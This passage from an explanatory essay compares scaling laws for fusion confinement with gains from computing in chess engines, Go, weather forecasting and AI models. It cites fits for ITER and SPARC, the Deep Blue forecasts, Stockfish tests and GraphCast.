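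Hall and colleagues fitted a separate law to each group in the latest database. The size exponent was 0.56 for the influential plasmas and 1.7 for the others. For ITER, the first law predicts 1.9 seconds and the second predicts 3.8. Hall and colleagues trust the higher figure because ITER's planned plasma is closer to the second group, and their program gives it an 84% probability of belonging there. They think the first law describes existing data but should not be used for prediction.

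This is a reasonable argument, but 84% is the probability of a classification, not the chance that ITER will reach 3.8 seconds. The program's balanced accuracy, which counts both groups equally, was only 77% on one set of additions and 74% on the other. Its training data also came from existing machines, all smaller than ITER. If the lower prediction were correct, keeping the planned plasma would take hundreds of megawatts of extra heating, and ITER would have to run a much weaker plasma instead.

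### Is a power law the right formula?

All of these forecasts use a power law, in which every variable multiplies the others and no effect levels off. Murari and colleagues argue that neither theory nor the data justify assuming this form. They used a program that tries many formulas, combines parts of the better ones and penalises unnecessary complexity. From 3,093 measurements, it selected a formula in which the benefit of higher density fades as density rises relative to the magnetic field.

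With ITER's values, the 1998 law predicts that doubling the density would lengthen the confinement time by 33%, while the alternative predicts only about 13%. Murari and colleagues concluded that ITER's confinement time could be about 20% shorter than the usual power laws predict, although the margins of error overlap.

In some experiments, the exponent also changes within a single machine. Wang and colleagues describe tests on ST40, a spherical tokamak, in which confinement time rose roughly as the magnetic field to the power 2.3 up to 0.8 tesla. Above that, a stronger field made little or no difference.

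Wang and colleagues found that a neural network, which is more flexible than a power law, predicted plasmas similar to its training data very accurately but became unreliable outside that range. They then kept a power law for the overall trend and used the network only to learn corrections to it. This made the predictions steadier, but they caution that this approach can't replace data on machines or plasma conditions missing from the database.

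Sauter and Martin (2000), in *Considerations on energy confinement time scalings*, found a formula with four variables that fitted as well as one with eight and gave the same forecast for an earlier ITER design. Size enters their formula through the heating per unit of volume, so the size exponent is exactly 2 when the total heating is fixed.

Butt and colleagues tested how many variables a law should have. They put the tokamaks in the order in which they entered the database, then used the earlier ones to predict the next. This comes much closer to the real task than measuring how well a law fits all the data at once. Predictions were most accurate with three variables and got worse as more were added. (The test was not a perfect replay of history, because they had chosen the variables using the whole database.) Their preferred law is

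τ = 0.123 · I^1.31 · P^−0.49 · R^1.05

with a reduction of about 10% for metal walls. With ITER's planned values, it gives about 2.9 seconds. The size exponent is only about half that of the 1998 law, but current has a larger exponent and heating does less harm, so the forecast falls by only a fifth.

### ITER and SPARC as tests

SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, may be the first tokamak to test these laws under conditions that earlier machines did not reach. It is smaller than JET but has much stronger magnets, made from superconductors that work at higher temperatures than ITER's. Its main field of 12.2 tesla should allow a current of 8.7 million amperes, compared with 5.1 million in JET's later experiments.

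| Law | Size exponent | Forecast for ITER | Forecast for SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPB98(y,2), 1998 | 1.97 | 3.62 s | 0.77 s |
| 2021 revision | 1.71 | 3.07 s | 0.77 s |
| Hall and colleagues, strong size dependence | 1.7 | 3.8 s | 0.88 s |
| Hall and colleagues, weak size dependence | 0.56 | 1.9 s | 0.46 s |
| Butt and colleagues, three variables, metal walls | 1.05 | 2.9 s | 0.68 s |

The 2021 revision and the strong-size law of Hall and colleagues have almost the same size exponent, but their predictions for ITER differ by more than 0.7 seconds. The size exponent therefore cannot be judged separately from the rest of the formula.

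SPARC's H-mode design aims for a Q of about 11. Butt and colleagues calculate that reaching it would take a current of 9.6 million amperes under their three-variable law, and 11.1 million under a four-variable version. The higher current would bring the plasma close to a dangerous instability even with the magnets at full strength.

SPARC had not yet operated as of August 2026, when *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) explained the company's confidence. CFS aims to achieve net energy in 2027, according to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*. A Q slightly above 1 would be historic for a tokamak, but it would not show which law is right. Researchers need confinement times measured in H-mode to determine that. Even those measurements will provide little evidence about the effect of size, because the database already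 includes machines larger than SPARC.

ITER will directly test the effect of size. Its plasma will have a volume of 840 cubic metres, six times that of the largest tokamak now running, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. In late November 2026, engineers lowered the seventh of nine sections of its core into place. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that assembly is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule. Research should begin in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039, more than 40 years after the 1998 law.

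Until a planned reactor runs, its forecast output can end up in the data used to fit a scaling law. Butt and colleagues fitted a power law relating fusion power to plasma current and found an exponent of 2.30, with an excellent fit, but two of their nine data points are the planned outputs of ITER and SPARC. Without those two points, the exponent is 1.98 and the fit is noticeably weaker. The formula based only on past experiments gives about 256 megawatts at ITER's current, roughly half the planned 500.

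### How the inference differs from AI

The fusion database has many measurements but covers few machines. The standard subset that Verdoolaege and colleagues used has 7,294 measurements from 18 tokamaks, and 68% of them come from JET and ASDEX Upgrade. Researchers can learn a lot about the effects of current and heating from thousands of measurements on one tokamak, but almost nothing about the effect of size, because the machine's size hardly changes. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, trained over 400 language models for a single study.

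AI researchers can also vary one input at a time, for example by training the same network on ten times as much text, or a larger network on the same text. Tokamak builders rarely can, because a larger machine normally has more current and more heating too. In the standard subset, current has a correlation of 0.69 with size and 0.83 with heat loss, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

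If every existing tokamak had a current I exactly proportional to its size R, a law with R²·I and a law with R·I² would fit the data equally well. For a new machine three times as large with three times the current, both predict a 27-fold increase in confinement time. For a machine of the same size with three times the current, the predictions are 3-fold and 9-fold. A law fitted to correlated data can therefore forecast well for a machine that follows the usual pattern, as ITER roughly does, and poorly for one that departs from it, such as SPARC.

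The extrapolation to ITER is modest by AI standards. ITER's plasma current is about three times JET's, and its predicted confinement time is about three times the longest in the database, whereas AI developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold every year. But AI developers can check whether the loss stays on the curve by training several models of intermediate size, and fusion researchers are not going to build a series of tokamaks between JET and ITER only to test the scaling law.

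AI scaling laws can also change when researchers re-examine them, as the Chinchilla refit showed, but researchers can settle many such disagreements by training more small models. Fusion researchers often can't get the missing evidence without a machine that takes decades to build.

Fusion researchers can check a fitted power law against the basic equations that govern a plasma. If two plasmas of different sizes match in properties such as relative pressure and collision rate, those equations require a particular relationship between their confinement times. That requirement rules out some combinations of exponents, though it does not determine their values. Researchers fitting curves to language models lack this advantage because they have no comparable equations.

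## Computer chess and weather forecasting: what more computing bought

A chess programmer can give the same program twice as much computing and count how many more games it wins, whereas fusion researchers cannot double the size of a tokamak and keep everything else the same. Chess and weather programs also depend on computing, as AI models do. For decades, people wrote the rules these programs followed, and faster computers let the programs apply those rules many more times.

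### How a chess program searches

A classical chess program builds a branching tree of positions from each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on. At a set depth, it scores each position by rules such as counting the pieces and checking whether the king is safe. It then works backwards to the best first move, assuming that both players always choose their best move.

Programmers measure depth in plies. A ply is one turn by one player, as IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* explains. If each player always has 10 possible moves, looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means evaluating a million. With b possible moves at each turn and a depth of d plies,

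positions = b^d, so d = log(positions) / log(b)

and depth grows only with the logarithm of computing.

Chess positions typically allow about 35 legal moves, but a program can skip most of them. Once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. With this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply took a machine of the early 1980s about six times as much computing, so three extra plies took about 6³, or 216, times as much.

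Whether strength also grows with the logarithm of computing depends on how much each extra ply adds to it. Programmers could find that out only by having their programs play games.

### The Elo rating

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating lead over the opponent, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. Players gain points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose points when they do worse.

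Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, caution that ratings earned against different groups of opponents are hard to compare, and that measuring small differences between top programs typically takes tens of thousands of games.

The choice of scale affects which kind of law researchers find. Suppose a program gains k points each time its computing grows tenfold, and two copies play each other with different amounts of computing, C₁ and C₂. By the Elo formula, the ratio of their scores is

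(C₁/C₂)^(k/400)

So if a program's Elo rating rises with the logarithm of its computing, the ratio of its score to its opponent's follows a power law in computing. If k is 200, the exponent is 0.5, and a program with four times the computing of an otherwise identical opponent scores twice as many points.

### Belle and the plan for Deep Blue

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a special-purpose chess computer that could examine 160,000 positions per second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In the late 1970s, Thompson played copies of Belle against each other in series of twenty games, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other. The four-ply copy scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply copy, a lead of about 240 Elo points. The five-ply copy scored 14½ against the four-ply copy, a lead of about 170. With only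 twenty games in each series, either lead could easily be wrong by 100 points.

*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) summarises Belle's gains as about 200 points per ply, or close to 100 points for each doubling of speed. The two figures don't quite agree, because 200 points per ply is 77 points per doubling if each extra ply takes six times the computing. Thompson also found that the gains shrank substantially beyond eight plies.

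But Deep Thought and Hitech, two faster machines of the 1980s, played well above the level Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and his colleagues, who built Deep Thought's successors at IBM, were unsure why. They suggested that Belle's design did not suit higher speeds, and that the newer machines searched promising lines more deeply. Deep searches may also need different chess knowledge.

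In October 1989, Deep Thought lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It was rated about 350 points below him, and the team thought he had effectively played another 200 points better because he had studied its games. At 200 points per ply, closing the 550-point gap would take about three more plies. To search that much deeper, Deep Thought's successor would need 216 times its speed of about 700,000 positions per second, or about 150 million.

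For planning, the team also had a more cautious estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, quoted in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). At that rate, gaining 550 points would require about 560 times the speed, or nearly 400 million positions per second. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997, a speed between the two estimates.

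This forecast preceded the machine and was roughly right. However, the machine's design had changed along with its speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reports that the machine had 480 custom chips. An early version of that chip already devoted two thirds of its area to evaluating positions, with rules for concepts such as king safety and trapped pieces. Deep Blue also won by only one point over six games, so the match measured its strength very roughly.

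### Five fields compared

Neil Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for the same pattern over several decades, in chess and four other fields. For each field they collected records of performance and computing and fitted the line

performance = a + b·log₁₀(computing)

where b is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
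|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | Error lower by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Temperature forecasts, 7 days ahead | 18 | Error lower by 0.30°F | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The last column shows how closely the data follow the line. At 100%, every point would lie exactly on it.

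The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019. Their ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from computer championships after that. The slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing is about 73 points per doubling. Computing grew by 38% a year, which at this slope corresponds to about 34 of the 38 points that programs gained per year on average.

The study measures computing in chess by positions per second, which is valid only if programs do a similar amount of work on each position. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that in one tournament, on hardware the organisers considered comparable, Stockfish searched about 150 million positions per second, while Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates each position with a large neural network, searched about 140,000. By this measure, Leela would appear to use about a thousandth of Stockfish's computing.

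In the board game Go, the average gain is almost the same as in chess, but the programs are much more scattered, typically about 400 points from the line. The methods also changed abruptly. From 2006, programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move partly by playing out many random games from it. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

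The evidence on protein folding is thin. Neil Thompson and his colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a regular contest to predict protein shapes, but could find computing figures for only five models. Two were versions of AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures.

Oil companies use computers to model how seismic waves travel through rock, which helps them decide where to drill. The researchers had planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. They estimate that a tenfold increase in computing raised BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling by 43 percentage points, while the rate otherwise fell by 14 points a year as the easier sites ran out. Neither number can be literally true for BP. Its computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which by this estimate would add about 230 percentage points to a rate that can't exceed 100%. The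 estimate depends on two large trends nearly cancelling out, so a small error in one would change the other considerably.

In all five fields, performance improved steadily as the amount of computing used grew exponentially. Moore's law made much of that growth affordable, though spending rose too. The cost of the leading chess machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, because programmers no longer needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion.

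The study also fits power laws to the same data and finds exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The exponent for chess is 0.05, the same as Kaplan and colleagues found for language models' loss, but this is a coincidence. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the result of any game.

Forecast errors do have a natural zero. For temperatures three days ahead, the exponent of about 0.035 means halving the error takes roughly 300 million times the computing. The power law fits these forecasts almost as well as the logarithmic line, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

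### Whether computing caused the gains

The percentages in the table measure correlation, which is weak evidence when both quantities grow steadily, as with Wright's law. In the weather data, the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing, so a line based on the year would fit the forecast errors almost as well as one based on computing. Over the same period, programs also improved, the number of satellites grew, and forecasters gained experience.

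Neil Thompson and his colleagues base their causal claim mainly on engineering tests. For example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can let a forecast calculation that normally takes one hour run for two, to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast, and use the result when it applies for funding. They also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. Both arguments show that computing helped, but neither shows that it accounts for 94% of the improvement. Thompson and his colleagues themselves credit computing together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

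They also compared changes from one data point to the next. If computing drives performance, large jumps in computing should come with large jumps in performance. In this test the slope for chess falls from 242 to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and computing explains only 3% of the variation. For weather, the effect is clear only for forecasts three days ahead. The relationship weakens less for Go, where the slope is 209 points. The test is harsh, since programmers may need years to make full use of a faster machine, but it makes the high percentages for chess and weather much less convincing.

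The study's appendix contains a controlled experiment on protein folding. The team behind Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, kept its program the same and calculated more candidate structures for each protein. For the hardest proteins, the fitted gain was 0.3 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in computing. (The text gives this as 3%, which doesn't match the regression's 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.) The historical comparison gave 6.7 points, more than 20 times as much. Most of that gain probably came from new methods such as AlphaFold, although they also needed much more computing.

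### Old programs on new computers

Chess allows a more direct test because many old programs still run. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) started with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, searching 17.5 million positions per move. It then repeatedly halved the program's thinking time and had each new version play the previous one. The table groups the twelve steps, from the least thinking time to the most.

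| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 17,100 | 1903 to 2439 | 268 points |
| 17,100 to 136,500 | 2439 to 2977 | 179 points |
| 136,500 to 1.1 million | 2977 to 3205 | 76 points |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 points |

The individual steps are noisy, and Hippke played only about 100 games at some of the higher speeds. But the gains clearly shrink, so this program's returns are worse than logarithmic. A program can't do better than perfect play, and strong programs draw most of their games against each other, which keeps their ratings close. In a similar test of another program, Houdini 3, the gain per doubling fell below 70 points only above 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

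The long historical line for chess can be straight even if each program's curve flattens, because programmers kept replacing their programs with new ones that made better use of the latest computers. Physicists similarly replaced each type of accelerator when it approached its limit. The slope of 73 points per doubling then describes progress across successive programs.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to separate how much progress came from better software, how much from bigger computers and how much from software adapted to bigger computers. Testers first find how little computing a new program needs to match an old one on the old computer. They then find how much computing the old program needs to match the new one on the new computer. If the new program needs 1/100 as much computing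 as the old one in the first test, but the old program needs 10,000 times as much as the new one in the second, much of the new software's advantage depends on having a fast machine.

The second part can be hard to do. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), a current version of Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer. That result shows that Rebel was much weaker, but not how much weaker.

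A comparison of two versions of Stockfish worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, good home computers became about eight times as fast at this task. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so hardware supplied about 38% of the combined improvement. Running Stockfish 3 with eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 Elo points, which was half of the gap between the two versions on one rating list and 30% of the gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke tested only very fast games, and the split between hardware and software may differ in slower ones.

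New programs also do well on slow machines. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2860 by searching fewer than 100,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue searched about 200 million every second. The comparison with Kasparov is rough, because Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs. Programs running on ordinary home computers reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, although a 1997 computer would have been fast enough for Stockfish 8 to do so.

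Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, used a small match on the same principle to test a claim by two strong players that all recent progress had come from faster computers. He ran the new program Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, the desktop should have given Shredder an advantage of about 410 points, but Komodo won 5–1. Six games are too few to measure the difference precisely, Shredder may not have used the modern processor efficiently, and Silver's employer, ChessBase, sold Komodo. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim.

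Researchers have made the same swap with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Epoch AI describes a study in which 2019 solvers running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers, so software and hardware had contributed about equally.

Older estimates used subtraction to separate software gains from hardware gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises a survey by Katja Grace, who found that gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For chess and Go, she estimated the gain from each doubling of hardware and attributed the remaining improvement to software. The result depends heavily on the estimated gain per doubling. A conversion published by Stockfish's developers and used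 in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) implies about 99 points per doubling, while the Deep Blue planning figure implies 60. For the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and 13, with three doublings of hardware, hardware accounts for 78% of the gain at 99 points per doubling and 48% at 60, compared with 50% in the direct test.

### Weather on a grid

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It starts from observed values of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each box, and uses the equations of physics to calculate how they change over a few minutes. It repeats this step until it reaches the day of the forecast.

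Smaller boxes can represent storms and mountains more accurately, but the computing required grows quickly as the boxes shrink. Halving their width gives four times as many columns of air. The model also has to take time steps about half as long, because wind and waves shouldn't cross much more than one box per step. The work therefore grows about eightfold, or about 16-fold if the boxes are also half as tall.

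The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, according to Neil Thompson and his colleagues. Under the eightfold rule, that takes nearly 13,000 times as much computing, even without more layers. Moving to 1-kilometre boxes with 200 layers would take another 2,000 times as much. Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the results vary, which can multiply the computing by 50 to 100.

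NOAA's average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. We can use the fitted lines to convert such gains into extra days of forecast range. At the same computing power, a five-day forecast has an error about 0.94°F larger than a three-day forecast, or 0.47°F for each extra day. Ten times the computing goes with an error 0.33°F smaller, so forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy takes about 26 times the computing. NOAA's computing grew by about 51% a year, so its forecasts gained a day of range roughly every eight years, close to meteorologists' usual rule of thumb of one day per decade.

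The physics of the atmosphere helps to explain why the returns are so low. Small errors in the starting conditions grow, and at first they grow roughly exponentially. If an error e₀ doubles every T days, it reaches the largest tolerable error E after

T·log₂(E/e₀) days

Halving the starting error therefore adds only T days of useful forecast, however small the error already is. In practice the limit is stricter, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed daily forecasts at about two weeks.

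More computing also explains only part of the improvement in starting conditions. Satellites now take measurements over oceans where forecasters once had almost none, and better methods combine these measurements with the previous forecast. NOAA's computing figures cover its whole forecasting system, so they include growth that may have done little to improve any particular temperature forecast.

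### Weather models that learn

Since 2023, neural networks have changed how much computing an accurate forecast takes. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on about four decades of reconstructed global weather. The model uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast up to ten days ahead. It was more accurate than ECMWF's leading physical model on about 90% of the measures DeepMind tested. A ten-day forecast took less than a minute on one specialised chip, whereas the physical model needed a supercomputer.

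ECMWF began running its own learned model as a regular service in February 2025. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast that uses about 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. At 0.33°F per tenfold change in computing, that cut should have increased the temperature error by about 0.8°F. NOAA instead reported better forecasts of large-scale weather, although the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms.

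The comparison leaves out the computing used to train the model and the physical models it depends on. Those physical models produced most of the training data by filling the gaps between past observations, and they still help to estimate the starting conditions for each forecast. Both agencies continue to run them. The saving is still large for a service that makes several forecasts a day, because it trains the model once and uses it thousands of times.

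### Written rules and learned rules

Belle and the physical weather models do nearly all of their computing when someone asks for a move or a forecast, so their performance falls immediately on a slower computer. A language model does a large part of its computing during training and reuses the result for every question. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues covers that training, whereas the curves for Belle and Stockfish 8 cover the computing used for each move. The closest equivalent in AI to computing per move is the additional computing that recent models use for each answer.

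IBM's team used 300,000 recorded games to prepare Deep Blue's opening moves, but more games would not have improved its search, because the program did not adjust itself to them. New examples can, by contrast, change how a learned program judges every position.

Modern chess and Go programs combine the two approaches. Stockfish added a small neural network for evaluating positions in 2020, and *Estimating Idea Production* shows a sudden jump in Stockfish's efficiency that year. A commenter on Christiano's post gives a more extreme example from Go. KataGo, which uses a trained network, can play at a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor core with almost no search. The commenter says older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters.
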